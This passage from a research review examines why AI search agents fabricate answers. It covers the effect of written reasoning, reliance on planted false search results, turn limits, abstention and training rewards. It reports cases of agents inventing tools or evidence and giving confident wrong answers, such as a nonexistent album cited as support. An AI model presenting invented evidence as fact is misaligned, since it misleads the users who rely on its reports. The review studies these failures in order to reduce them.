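Reasoning before acting helps agents plan their searches, but it may also make them more likely to answer without evidence. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two sets of 296 requests that a model could not fulfil. In one set, the model had no tools and had to respond to questions such as what time it was in a particular village. In the other, it had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. An honest model would say that it lacked the right tool, so inventing a tool or using the irrelevant one counted as a hallucination.

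They trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools in two ways. The training questions, rewards and settings were the same, but one version had to write out its reasoning before acting and the other did not:

| Version of the model | Hallucination with no tool | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
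| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

This is a direct intervention, and it complicates the incentive argument. Both versions had the same reward, so if the reward explained everything, their hallucination rates should have risen about equally. But the version that reasoned also learned much more about using tools, as its higher score shows. Some of its extra hallucination may have come from learning more strongly that a tool call leads to a reward.

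Yin and colleagues also trained the model on school-level maths problems that involved no tools, and its hallucination rates still rose, so the model had not simply learned to overuse the tools in its training. It also kept most of its ability to follow instructions. Its score on a standard instruction-following test fell only from 62.4 to 59.8 after the tool training with reasoning.

The effect was much smaller in some newer models. Users can switch Qwen3-8B's reasoning on or off. With no tool available, the model hallucinated 4.1% of the time with reasoning off and 5.4% with it on. With an irrelevant tool, the rates were 36.2% and 56.8%.

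When no tool was available, the model trained with written reasoning hallucinated 90.2% of the time. Telling it not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered that rate only to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and invented responses lowered it to 55.8%, but the model's score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

These results apply only indirectly to search agents because they mainly concern invented tool calls, although the models sometimes made up the tool's output too. Yin and colleagues tested single requests, whereas a search agent has a working tool and may use it many times before it gives up. They acknowledge that they cannot fully explain why reasoning has this effect.

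### Trusting a false source is a different problem

Sometimes an agent gives a wrong answer without hallucinating because the evidence it found is false, as with the fan page that gave Britney Spears's birthplace as Kentwood.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026; not the G-ReAct team) gave 14 models 418 factual questions and a web search tool, then rewrote the search results to contain a wrong answer. For a question about the German chancellor, for example, the results might name Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. When the wrong answer was plausible, the models repeated it 68.0% of the time on average. They even repeated answers of the wrong kind, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, 12.6% of the time.

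Models adopted the plausible false answer 56.4% of the time even on questions they had answered correctly without tools. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they had no tools, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading the altered search results. On multi-step questions from MuSiQue, the models adopted the false answer 58.9% of the time overall, and 47.3% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without tools.

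On a smaller set of questions, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) each adopted the false answer about half the time.

Yang and colleagues changed the search results, so their work is clear evidence that a false source can cause a wrong answer. It is less certain how the agents interpreted the conflict, because that comes from reading their reasoning. Some agents questioned a result and even mentioned the correct answer, but then gave the user the false one without a warning.

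Agents seem to fall back on memory when a search returns nothing useful, but when it returns a plausible answer, they often prefer that answer to what they remember. Reasoning made Qwen3-8B more likely to invent or misuse a tool, but it made two other Qwen models less likely to accept a false search result. The larger of those two accepted false results 57.7% of the time with reasoning, down from 75.7% without it.

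Training an agent to rely only on retrieved text might therefore prevent it from inventing Houston but make it more likely to accept Kentwood.

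## What happens when an agent reaches its turn limit?

An agent whose search has failed can usually search again. Once it reaches its turn limit, it has to answer with whatever it has found, abstain, or return nothing. Which of these happens depends on the model and on the program that runs it. This section covers limits that apply while an agent is answering a question, and the next covers limits during training, which also affect how much an agent searches.

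### Most programs ask for an answer anyway

A forced final answer is one that the agent has to give, with its tools switched off, once it has used all its turns or filled its context window. Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026) describe a typical example in *W&D*, a Salesforce study of "wide and deep" search. At the limit, their program sends the agent a message that it has run out of turns and that "you have to output the final answer with the specified format", which has one field for the agent's reasoning and one for its complete final answer. They explain that this is meant to get an answer from the available information instead of letting the agent stop without one.

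Neither the message nor the format includes an option for when the agent hasn't found the answer. Nothing forbids the agent from writing "not found" in the answer field. But it is told at the start to give a final answer only when it has sufficient information, and at the limit it is told to give one regardless.

*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar procedure for agents that write research reports. The agent gets 20 turns, including the one in which it writes the report, and a fairly small context window. If it reaches either limit without a valid report, the program stops all tool use and the model completes the report from the question and its trajectory. The agent's standing instructions require a complete, non-empty report and don't cover what to do if evidence is missing, but they do require every significant factual claim to cite a page that the agent has opened,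 which should discourage invention.

Stopping early also does less harm to a report than to a short answer. A report can cover what the agent found and leave out the rest, but an agent asked which town Britney Spears was born in can't give a partial answer.

A program can even throw away the evidence the agent has collected. Yen and colleagues tested a version of ReAct in which every search added the text of ten web pages to the context window. When the window overflowed, the program asked the model the question without any tools, so the model had to answer from memory even though it might already have retrieved dozens of pages.

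### A simple model of running out of turns

A short calculation shows how much a limit can matter. Suppose a question needs four successful searches, the agent makes one search per turn, and each search succeeds half the time. The agent runs out of turns with incomplete evidence if it has had three successes or fewer. With a limit of *n* turns, the chance of this is:

(C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + C(*n*, 2) + C(*n*, 3)) ÷ 2ⁿ

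Here, C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* searches succeed. For ten turns, the result is (1 + 10 + 45 + 120) ÷ 1,024, or about 17%.

| Turn limit | Evidence incomplete at the limit | The same, if one question in five has no findable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | 95% |
| 10 | 17% | 34% |
| 32 | About 1 in 780,000 | 20% |

The middle column assumes that searches succeed or fail independently. In practice, failures tend to occur together, because if the search engine doesn't have the right page, rewording the query will fail every time. The last column crudely accounts for this, and in that column extra turns soon stop helping.

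The model also depends on three optimistic assumptions: that the agent always recognises a useful result, never stops early and never fills its context window.

As with the earlier calculation for long chains, these figures are not fabrication rates, because an agent with incomplete evidence can still abstain.

### Raising the limit for the same agent

The cleanest way to test a limit is to change it and keep everything else the same. Lin and colleagues did this with GPT-5 on 100 BrowseComp questions, allowing one tool call per turn:

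| Turn limit | Correct answers | Average turns used |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 8% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 44% | 9.7 |
| 25 | 55% | 20.3 |
| 50 | 60% | 31.9 |
| 100 | 66% | 45.7 |
| 150 | 70% | 49.8 |
| 300 | 67% | 54.7 |

With a limit of 10 turns, the agent used 9.7 on average, so at least 70% of its attempts must have reached the limit. Accuracy rose by 22 percentage points as the limit increased from 10 to 100 turns. With only 100 questions, the differences at higher limits are small enough to be due to chance.

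Dragic, Rio and Ifrah (2026), in *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs*, found a similar pattern and also counted how often the agent ran out of tool calls, which they limited to between 10 and 50. Their agent answers questions about a fictional bicycle factory by exploring a network of linked concepts and database tables rather than searching the web.

With a limit of ten calls, the agent ran out on 118 of 258 questions and got 63.6% of all the questions right. With 30 calls, it ran out on 11, and accuracy levelled off after that. On a smaller set of 148 questions, the number of times it ran out fell from 62 to 3. The agent used 11 to 13 turns on average when the limit was high enough, so it left most of a higher limit unused.

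With ten calls, at least 24 of the agent's forced answers must have been correct, because it chose to stop on 140 of the 258 questions but answered about 164 correctly. It may have found the data for these on its last call or guessed, and the score doesn't show which.

*OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested its agent on BrowseComp-Plus, where the needed documents are known, so it could check whether extra turns led to more evidence. As the turn limit rose, the agent found those documents more often and answered more questions correctly, though both measures began to level off at around 100 turns. The agent was right 86.7% of the time when it had opened at least one of the needed documents, and 7.9% when it had opened none.

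The same turn limit affects some agents more than others. Zhu and colleagues tested agents with limits ranging from 2 to 14 turns. The agent they had trained to gather evidence efficiently scored 67.7 out of 100 for its reports with a limit of eight turns, while an agent trained only on the quality of its final reports scored at most 66.4 at any limit.

These experiments are good evidence that a low turn limit makes agents less accurate, but weaker evidence about fabrication, because none of them separated invented answers from honest reports of failure. The factory questions all have answers in the data, so they can't show whether the agent would abstain when the data has no answer.

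### Agents often hit a different limit

*Lost in the Maze* does measure unsupported claims. Yen and colleagues began by sorting attempts at BrowseComp questions by how they ended. They found that three popular kinds of agent fail for different reasons:

| Agent | How it works | Main reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Pastes the text of every search result into its context | The context window fills up |
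| Search-o1 | Summarises the search results before adding them to its context | It runs out of turns |
| Open Deep Research, from Hugging Face | A manager agent passes tasks to a search agent | It stops too early with a wrong answer |

Raising the turn limit would probably help Search-o1, but it would do little for the other two agents, which often fail before they reach it. Open Deep Research never used a tool in about 10% of its attempts.

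Yen and colleagues then built an agent called SLIM, for "Simple Lightweight Information Management", which adds much less text to its context:

1. A search returns only the title, address and a short excerpt of each of the top ten results.
2. If a result looks promising, the agent can open that page with a separate tool, which returns only the section most relevant to what the agent is looking for.
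3. After every 50 turns, the model summarises everything so far, and the summary replaces the full record.

This leaves room for up to 150 turns. Yen and colleagues compared the four agents on 300 BrowseComp questions, all using OpenAI's o3 model. They chose turn limits that made the agents cost roughly the same to run:

| Agent | Turn limit | Correct | Abstained | Wrong answer | Unsupported claims in wrong answers |
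|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 10 | 7.0% | 1.0% | 92.0% | 56.7% |
| Open Deep Research | 20 | 20.0% | 32.3% | 47.7% | 96.2% |
| Search-o1 | 50 | 48.3% | 4.3% | 47.4% | 46.8% |
| SLIM | 150 | 56.0% | 27.7% | 16.3% | 19.0% |

(The "wrong answer" column is whatever remains after subtracting correct answers and abstentions, so it may include a few technical errors.)

The last column shows what Yen and colleagues call the hallucination rate, which is the share of claims in an agent's explanation of its answer that its tool results don't support. They had o3 split each explanation into at most ten claims, then check each one against everything the agent's tools had returned. A claim counted as supported if any single result supported it. In one example, the question was about the Kenyan actor Nick Mutuma, but the agent named the Filipino singer Angeline Quinto and wrote that she satisfied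 every clue. Two of the four claims in its explanation had no support, so the rate for that attempt was 50%.

These rates are averages over attempts that ended in a wrong answer rather than an abstention. SLIM's 19.0% therefore means that about a fifth of the claims behind its wrong answers had no support, not that it hallucinated on 19% of the questions. The figure leaves out all correct answers, including lucky guesses.

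Hallucination rates did not consistently fall as turn limits rose. SLIM had the highest limit and the lowest rate, but Open Deep Research had twice as many turns as ReAct and a much higher rate. ReAct's result is also weak evidence of what an agent can do with ten turns, because in most of its attempts with that limit, ReAct overflowed its context window and answered from memory.

A turn limit is not a good guide to how much these agents search. Running on GLM-4.7 Flash instead of o3, Search-o1 made about 155 tool calls per BrowseComp question with a limit of 50 turns, three times as many as SLIM made with a limit of 150. The count is high because Search-o1 opens every search result on each turn, and Yen and colleagues count each opened page as a tool call.

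Yen and colleagues think SLIM hallucinates less because it can choose which pages to open, which keeps irrelevant text out of its context. This is plausible, but SLIM differs from the other agents in its tools, its summaries and its turn limit, so the comparison cannot show which of these reduced hallucination.

### SLIM's abstentions

SLIM also abstained on 63% of the questions it did not answer correctly, compared with 8% for Search-o1. Yen and colleagues treat this as a weakness, because an agent that lacks information could use its remaining turns to look for more. A user worried about invented answers might see it as SLIM's main advantage, because SLIM gave wrong answers to only 16% of the questions, about a third of Search-o1's rate.

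Some of those abstentions were needless, though. For 30.7% of the questions, the correct answer appeared in SLIM's search results but the agent did not use it. These questions and the 27.7% on which SLIM abstained all fall within the 44% that it failed to answer correctly. The two groups must therefore overlap, and on at least 27.7 + 30.7 − 44.0 = 14.4% of all the questions, SLIM abstained even though the correct answer had appeared in its search results.

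ReAct overlooked the correct answer in this way on only 0.7% of questions, mainly because it rarely found the answer. Agents find more evidence when they search for longer, but they still have to recognise it.

### A high limit does not guarantee a good search

Agents do not always search on every turn, although the simple model assumed they do. In one of Li and colleagues' failed attempts, the agent searched only once in its 100 turns. The question was about a battle monument near a nursing home and a waste facility. For 71 turns, the agent wrote notes such as "Search for" followed by a description of the monument, but never called the search tool. It searched on turn 72, found nothing useful, spent its last 28 turns writing more notes, and ended with an empty answer.

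This was a complete failure, but it was not a fabrication. The user got nothing, which is at least not misleading.

In another attempt, the agent had to identify a musician from clues about album releases and record labels. It made 64 searches but opened no pages, so it saw only short excerpts. Near the end, it wrote that "given the time, maybe it's best to guess the answer", although its instructions did not mention time and it had not reached its turn limit. It answered "Tyler, The Creator" and cited a 35th album that doesn't exist as evidence. The correct answer was Gyedu-Blay Ambolley, a Ghanaian highlife musician.

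The agent reported 55% confidence in this answer, which would have given a careful reader some warning. There was less warning in a third case, where the question asked for an artist whose song had been shortlisted as a presidential candidate's campaign song. By turn 13, the agent had read that one of the songs under consideration was by KT Tunstall, the correct answer. But it confused being shortlisted with winning, and spent another 77 turns trying to make the winner, Céline Dion, fit the other clues. It wrote in its notes at one point that a clue didn't match, yet still answered "Céline Dion" with 92% confidence.

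A higher limit would not have fixed any of these attempts. Better tools might have helped the agent that never opened a page. In a test of another model, GPT-OSS-120B, on BrowseComp-Plus, Li and colleagues found that letting the agent open pages as well as search raised its accuracy from 43.9% to 56.4%. Adding a tool that finds exact words on a page raised it to 62.2%. The agent also made fewer tool calls, about 50 per question instead of 71.

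In about 97,000 trajectories that Li and colleagues generated with GPT-OSS-120B, failed attempts used almost twice as many tool calls as successful ones (71.7 against 38.4). The long searches didn't necessarily cause the failures, since hard questions probably lead to both. But many failed attempts already included plenty of searches, so more may not have helped.

### More searching can make an agent less willing to abstain

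Extra turns are useful only if there is something to find. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when there is not. Its benchmark, OverSearchQA, has 1,188 questions, half of which have no definite answer. Some of these ask about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, and some have a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay. Others leave out something essential, such as whether "What is the capital of Georgia?" refers to the country or the US state.

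Xie and colleagues count a response as an abstention if it withholds a direct answer, which includes asking the user to clarify. They varied the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. On answerable questions, accuracy rose sharply with the first search, peaked at around seven and then levelled off. On unanswerable questions, the model abstained less often as the limit rose. Since only the limit changed, this is direct evidence that allowing more searches can weaken abstention.

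However, the effect is small for most models. Xie and colleagues also tested nine models without search and with up to ten searches. They report that the average rate of correct abstention fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, a relative drop of 12.8%. Most of this drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. For the other eight, the average fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi-K2, abstained slightly more often with search. Meanwhile, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%.

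The drop probably occurs because searches seldom return pages indicating that a question has no answer. Xie and colleagues sorted the documents that six models retrieved for unanswerable questions. When all the relevant evidence indicated that the question had no answer, the models abstained 89% to 99% of the time. When all of it seemed to support an answer, they abstained only 16% to 20% of the time. But at most about a fifth of the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer. People write about what they know, so an extra search is more likely to find a page that seems to support an answer than one indicating that there is none.

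Differences between the two benchmarks may explain why SLIM abstained often despite having the highest turn limit. Answers to BrowseComp questions are hard to find, and a page that fits one clue will usually fail the others. A search for the capital of Georgia, by contrast, immediately returns a page that names a capital.

### Changing what the agent is told

An agent that doesn't know its limit may run out of turns in the middle of a search. Lin and colleagues therefore add a message before each turn stating how many steps remain. Dragic and colleagues tell their agent its budget at the start and warn it once it has used about 80%. The agent can then save its last few calls for checking its answer or trying the most promising lead.

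Lin and colleagues adopted the countdown because earlier work had found that such warnings improve performance. But both teams used warnings in all their tests of different limits, so the results don't show how much the warnings helped. Neither team measured whether the warnings affected fabrication. A countdown could make an agent more careful, or it could rush the agent into a guess, as an imagined shortage of time seems to have done in the search for the Ghanaian musician.

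It may matter more whether the instructions allow the agent to abstain. Xie and colleagues tried three ways of encouraging this, with up to ten searches, and averaged the results over six models:

| Instructions | Correct answers on answerable questions | Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Say that abstaining is acceptable | 69.9% | 60.2% |
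| Give examples of good abstentions | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Have the model first judge whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% |

Telling the models they could abstain raised correct abstentions by ten percentage points and lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. That is a good trade if wrong answers are harmful, although the models still answered about 40% of the unanswerable questions.

Xie and colleagues put these instructions at the start of the task, not at the turn limit, and their questions were mostly simpler than BrowseComp's. Developers could easily add a similar sentence to the prompt that forces a final answer, such as "If you did not find the answer, say so." The results suggest that this would help, but Xie and colleagues didn't test it. Developers can also train an agent to abstain, which a later section covers.

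### Making several searches in one turn

An agent with few turns can do more in each one. Lin and colleagues required GPT-5 to make several tool calls at once. With a limit of ten turns, its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 44% with one call per turn to 56% with eight. With a limit of 25, it rose from 55% with one call to 68% with three.

The benefit shrank as the limit rose. With 100 turns, three calls per turn scored 68% and one call scored 66%, too close to distinguish. But with three calls the agent needed about half as many turns, and the cost for 100 questions fell from $102.50 to $65.70. With eight calls per turn, accuracy was slightly lower, at 63%. The best result at this limit, 74%, came from starting with three calls per turn and reducing the number later, so that the agent searched broadly first and narrowly afterwards.

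In the simple model, making several calls per turn helps when turns are few. Suppose the agent makes three attempts at the same fact in each turn, and each attempt still succeeds half the time. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. With a limit of four turns, the agent's evidence would be incomplete in 1 − 0.875⁴, or 41%, of runs instead of 94%. This assumes that the three attempts fail independently, which is optimistic if they are three wordings of the same query.

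Repeated calls can also help an agent detect invented evidence. For one of Lin and colleagues' questions, about tuition fees at Virginia Tech, the agent found the right PDF, but the tool could not extract its text. A second model, used to summarise web pages, received an empty document and made up an answer. The agent accepted that answer when it made one call per turn, but when it made several, it got different made-up answers, concluded that they were unreliable, searched again and found the correct figure.

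The first made-up answer, like the false fan page about Britney Spears, would pass a check against the agent's trajectory. But this answer was made up inside the agent's own tool.

Even with parallel calls, an agent still needs several turns when each fact depends on the one before, as on the perfume question. A chain of four such facts usually needs at least four turns, however many calls the agent makes per turn. The gains from parallel calls may also depend on the model. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, scored 38% on BrowseComp with one call per turn and 39% with three.

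## Does training with more turns reduce fabrication?

Developers limit the number of turns during training as well as during use, so an agent can only practise searches that fit within the training limit. Training with more turns might reduce fabrication if it taught agents to keep searching until they found the evidence. It can lead to longer searches and more correct answers on hard questions. Researchers have rarely counted unsupported answers, so it is much less clear whether training with more turns also reduces them.

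### Why early systems allowed so few turns

Long attempts slow training down because reinforcement learning usually runs a batch of attempts in parallel and updates the model once they have all finished. If seven attempts take two minutes each and an eighth takes 20, the processors running the short attempts sit idle for 18 minutes, and the batch uses only (7 × 2 + 20) ÷ (8 × 20), or 21%, of the available computing time. When Gao and colleagues trained ASearcher, the longest attempts produced about 100 times as much text as the shortest.

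Long attempts also fill the context window, and if an agent runs out of room before it answers, an outcome reward has no answer to score. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model with room for either 64,000 or 128,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. With the smaller limit, the agent's searches became shorter as training went on, and only 67.0% of its attempts ended in a valid answer, compared with 99.9% with the larger one. It got 22.8% of xbench-DeepSearch questions right instead of 59.8%. The same model had scored 51.1% before this training, so training with too little room may have been worse than no training at all. (The smaller limit may also have applied during the test, which would account for some of the drop.)

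Long attempts can make learning unstable. Under a simple outcome reward, every action in an attempt shares one score. That score provides very little information about any one search in an attempt with 100 searches, compared with a fair amount in an attempt with two.

### How ASearcher trains with up to 128 turns

Gao and colleagues dealt with the delays by making training asynchronous. Each attempt runs independently, and they update the model as soon as enough attempts have finished, while the longer ones continue. This let them set the limit at 32 turns for their 7- and 14-billion-parameter models and 128 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

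The drawback of asynchronous training is that the model may be updated during a long attempt, so some of what it learns from is out of date. Zhao and colleagues found that outdated attempts can lower accuracy, though they did not test asynchronous training itself. When they collected attempts at 512 questions instead of 32 between rounds of updates, the accuracy of an agent trained with Search-R1's method fell from 49.5% to 43.1%. Another model was much less sensitive to this change.

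Training ASearcher also required questions that took a long search to answer. Gao and colleagues had a language model make them by repeatedly rewriting simple ones, such as "When was Michael P. Hein born?" One kind of rewrite, injection, adds facts that the agent has to trace. Here, it replaced Hein's name with a description of a county executive in New York who had allowed the Catskill Mountain Railroad to keep running. The other, fuzzing, makes a detail less specific, so the railroad became "a historic mountain railway".

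Blurring can leave a question with several valid answers. To guard against this, Gao and colleagues had QwQ-32B, the model underlying ASearcher, attempt each question without tools, then checked whether any answers that differed from the expected one were also valid. They also removed questions it answered correctly from memory. The 14,107 starting questions yielded 25,624 new ones, which averaged 4.3 injections and 2.1 blurred details each.

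Removing the questions that the model could answer from memory may reduce fabrication, because a guess is then less likely to earn a reward and training should reinforce fewer lucky guesses. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they also trained on questions from standard sets.

The largest model went through two stages of training. The first used questions of mixed difficulty, and the second kept only those that needed at least five tool calls:

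| Agent | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1-32B | 28.6% | 19.5% |
| ASearcher before reinforcement learning | 43.7% | 28.7% |
| ASearcher after the first stage | 52.8% | 42.1% |
| ASearcher after the second stage | 58.7% | 51.1% |

(The second row comes from subtracting the reported gains from the final scores. The 2026 conference version gives the final GAIA score as 58.1%.)

The 30-point gap between ASearcher and Search-R1 on GAIA is weaker evidence for a higher turn limit than its size suggests, because half of it existed before ASearcher had any reinforcement learning. That half must come from other differences, such as the underlying model and the instructions. The other half came from training, which combined a high turn limit with harder questions.

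After training, Gao and colleagues also made the agent use its tools for at least a set number of turns before answering. As they raised this minimum, the agent's average accuracy on GAIA, xbench-DeepSearch and FRAMES improved. This suggests that the agent sometimes stopped too early, but it doesn't test the effect of training with longer searches.

The agent may also have consulted its sources more closely during the second stage. It wrote words such as "doc" and "mention" more often, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that it was referring to what it had retrieved. This is weak evidence, because an agent can just as easily write "the document mentions" before an invented fact.

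### A higher limit made some agents worse

Zhao and colleagues tested turn limits more systematically. They trained Qwen3-8B with limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 turns, using Search-R1's method and the three others described earlier that credit individual steps. They then tested every agent with all four limits. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of questions when the limit was the same in training and testing:

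| Training method | 4 turns | 8 turns | 16 turns | 32 turns | Average searches, 4-turn limit | Average searches, 32-turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 49.5% | 44.3% | 37.9% | 43.3% | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| GiGPO | 47.2% | 43.4% | 45.0% | 42.3% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| IGPO | 49.1% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 44.9% | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Tree-GRPO | 44.6% | 44.7% | 42.7% | 44.3% | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Three of the four methods did about five percentage points better when trained with a limit of 4 turns than with a limit of 32, and the fourth did about equally well with both. Giving an agent more turns in testing than it had in training hardly helped either. Zhao and colleagues report a largest gain of 0.3 points, although one of their detailed results shows 0.5.

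The paper attributes the lower scores to unstable training, and the uneven results are consistent with this. With Search-R1's method, for example, a limit of 16 turns scored lower than a limit of 32, which would be odd if the extra turns themselves were harmful.

The last two columns also show that a high limit often did not lead to a long search. Only the agent trained with Search-R1's method searched much more when the limit was 32, and two of the others searched slightly less. These results are therefore better evidence of what happens when an agent leaves turns unused than of how agents behave once they have learned to search for a long time.

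Giving an agent fewer turns than it had in training could be much more damaging. An agent trained with Search-R1's method and a limit of 8 turns averaged four searches per question and got 44.3% right. With a limit of 4 in testing, it got only 21.0% right. Many of its attempts probably hit the limit before it had finished searching, but Zhao and colleagues do not report whether it then guessed or gave no answer.

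### Do easier questions explain the conflict?

Zhao and colleagues note that their questions can almost always be answered within eight searches. With a limit of four turns, three of their agents averaged only about two searches, so the limit probably did not restrict them much. ASearcher's second stage, by contrast, used only questions that a four-turn agent would have had little chance of answering from evidence.

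Other results support this explanation. When Gao and colleagues kept the limit at 128 but used another project's questions, their agent averaged only about four tool calls during training. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that standard one- and two-step questions, such as those in HotpotQA, do not teach an agent to search for many turns.

A study of legal research shows what happens when a limit really is too low. Kalyan and Andrews (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Multi-Turn Search Agents*, built a set of 2,300 questions from five years of Singapore court judgments. Their agent could search by keyword or by meaning, and open any section of a judgment. They trained Qwen3-14B on this task and compared it with larger commercial models that had the same tools:

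| Agent | Accuracy | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a single retrieval | 33% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 53% | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 5.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 81% | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 85% | 6.2 |

The trained agent beat some of the strongest models of the time, though it had the advantage of training on this kind of question. It also learned to take more turns, even though its reward included a bonus for taking fewer.

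Kalyan and Andrews then made the agents answer after a set number of turns, from one to ten. Every agent did better with more turns, but the untrained Qwen model stopped improving after about six, while the trained one and Gemini kept improving up to ten. Gemini did better than the trained Qwen model when given fewer than five turns and worse when given more. Training had therefore mainly taught the smaller Qwen model to make use of a long search.

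When the training was repeated with a limit of two turns, the share of the agent's answers that cited the correct document stayed at around 10% to 15% throughout. Without that limit, the share rose from about 40% to 85% over 300 training steps.

Kalyan and Andrews argue that the agent succeeded too rarely to learn, but that may be only part of the reason. The agent made six attempts at each question. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 47% of questions (1 − 0.9⁶), which would still leave quite a few examples to learn from. The real figure would be lower because questions vary in difficulty. Two turns may also have been too few to find and read the right judgment, however well the agent searched.

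This experiment could also have revealed something about fabrication, because the reward ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer. An agent with only two turns might have learned to admit that it had not found the evidence. Its share of correct citations would still have stayed low, as it did, even though the agent had become more honest. Kalyan and Andrews recorded how often their agents said "I don't know", but the published results do not include those figures.

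Question difficulty probably explains much of the conflict between these results. A higher turn limit helps when the questions need it, and otherwise gives training more chances to go wrong. The studies also differ in other ways. ASearcher is a larger model that could reason at length before training and could open web pages, whereas Zhao and colleagues' agents could only search a copy of Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues also limited responses to 4,096 tokens. If that limit applied to a whole attempt, an agent would have had little chance to use 32 turns. Repeating their comparison with harder questions and a higher token limit would resolve much of this uncertainty.

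### Longer searches are not always better

An agent that searches more does not necessarily find more. When Zhao and colleagues compared their trained agents' queries with the untrained model's, as described earlier, they also measured how often the queries returned documents that the agent had already seen:

| Training method | Average searches | Supporting documents found: trained agent | Supporting documents found: untrained model | Repeated documents: trained agent | Repeated documents: untrained model |
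|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 2.0 | 37.2% | 41.7% | 4.2% | 7.9% |
| GiGPO | 1.7 | 49.6% | 40.0% | 10.5% | 7.6% |
| IGPO | 3.0 | 43.1% | 43.6% | 40.2% | 36.0% |
| Tree-GRPO | 2.1 | 39.8% | 42.6% | 26.5% | 8.7% |

IGPO's agent searched the most, but it had already seen about 40% of the documents it retrieved. GiGPO's agent searched the least and wrote the best queries. Search-R1's method, which rewards only the final answer, produced the least repetition.

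Zhao and colleagues trace these habits to the rewards. IGPO rewards each search according to how much it raises the probability that the model gives to the correct answer:

reward for a search = log(probability after the search) − log(probability before it)

If a search raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the reward is log 0.4 − log 0.1, or about 1.39. When the final answer is wrong, the agent learns mostly from these rewards for individual searches, which encourages it to keep searching.

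GiGPO instead gives more credit to actions near the end of an attempt. If credit shrank by 10% for each step back from the last one, the first action in a successful two-step attempt would earn 0.9, and the first in a five-step attempt would earn 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The agent therefore learns to finish quickly.

An agent that learns to finish quickly may give an unsupported answer because it stops before finding the evidence, and one that keeps retrieving the same pages may do so because it runs out of turns. Zhao and colleagues measured only whether the final answers matched the reference answers, so their results don't show whether either happened.

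Agents can also learn by imitation to search too much. Wu and colleagues found that training an agent on recorded trajectories before reinforcement learning made it run many searches even on simple questions.

### The long-horizon agents of 2026

Some newer agents make far more tool calls than ASearcher. *VGR-Searcher* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to answer questions that involve both web pages and images. During reinforcement learning, the agent's tool calls per attempt rose from 143 to 175, and its average reward rose from 0.43 to 0.60. It scored 44.8% on BrowseComp, up from 22.2% before training.

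However, most of its improvement came from imitating a stronger model. Its average score across ten benchmarks with images rose from 48.3% to 66.2% after imitation, and then to 68.9% after reinforcement learning. When Guo and colleagues skipped imitation, reinforcement learning raised the score to 58.1%.

*Search More, Think Less* (2026), from a team at OPPO, reports a score of 48.6% on BrowseComp for an agent that runs several searches at once. With a limit of 100 steps, the agent used 70.7% fewer steps than an earlier long-horizon agent and was more accurate. A long search therefore does not require a long chain of turns. Both agents remain well behind the largest commercial models, several of which score above 80%.

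Nong and colleagues made room for longer searches by deleting old search results. Their agent keeps all its own notes and queries but only its five most recent tool results. Agents trained this way averaged 54.9 tool calls instead of 29.5, and their accuracy on xbench-DeepSearch rose from 49.6% to 59.8%.

But the agent can only use a deleted page if it took good notes. Nong and colleagues found 55 attempts in which a deleted result had contained evidence for the answer. In 44 of them, the agent had recorded that evidence before the result was deleted. The other 11 were all among the 32 attempts with more than 40 tool calls. Without notes on the evidence, the agent would have had to search again, abstain or guess. Even when the notes survive, the agent cannot check them against the original page without reopening it.

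### How training treats attempts that run out of room

Developers also have to decide how training handles an attempt that reaches its limit before the agent answers. They can give the attempt no reward, exclude it from training, or force an answer and score it. These choices could affect guessing quite differently.

Suppose an agent attempts a question eight times and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Two attempts end in a correct answer, two end in a wrong one, and four reach the limit. If the program forces those four to answer, one guesses correctly. The earlier formula for the advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages an attempt, gives these results:

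| Treatment | Correct answer before the limit | Wrong answer before the limit | Attempt that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Exclusion | +1.00 | −1.00 | No effect |
| Forced answer | +1.29 | −0.77 | +1.29 for the lucky guess, −0.77 for the others |

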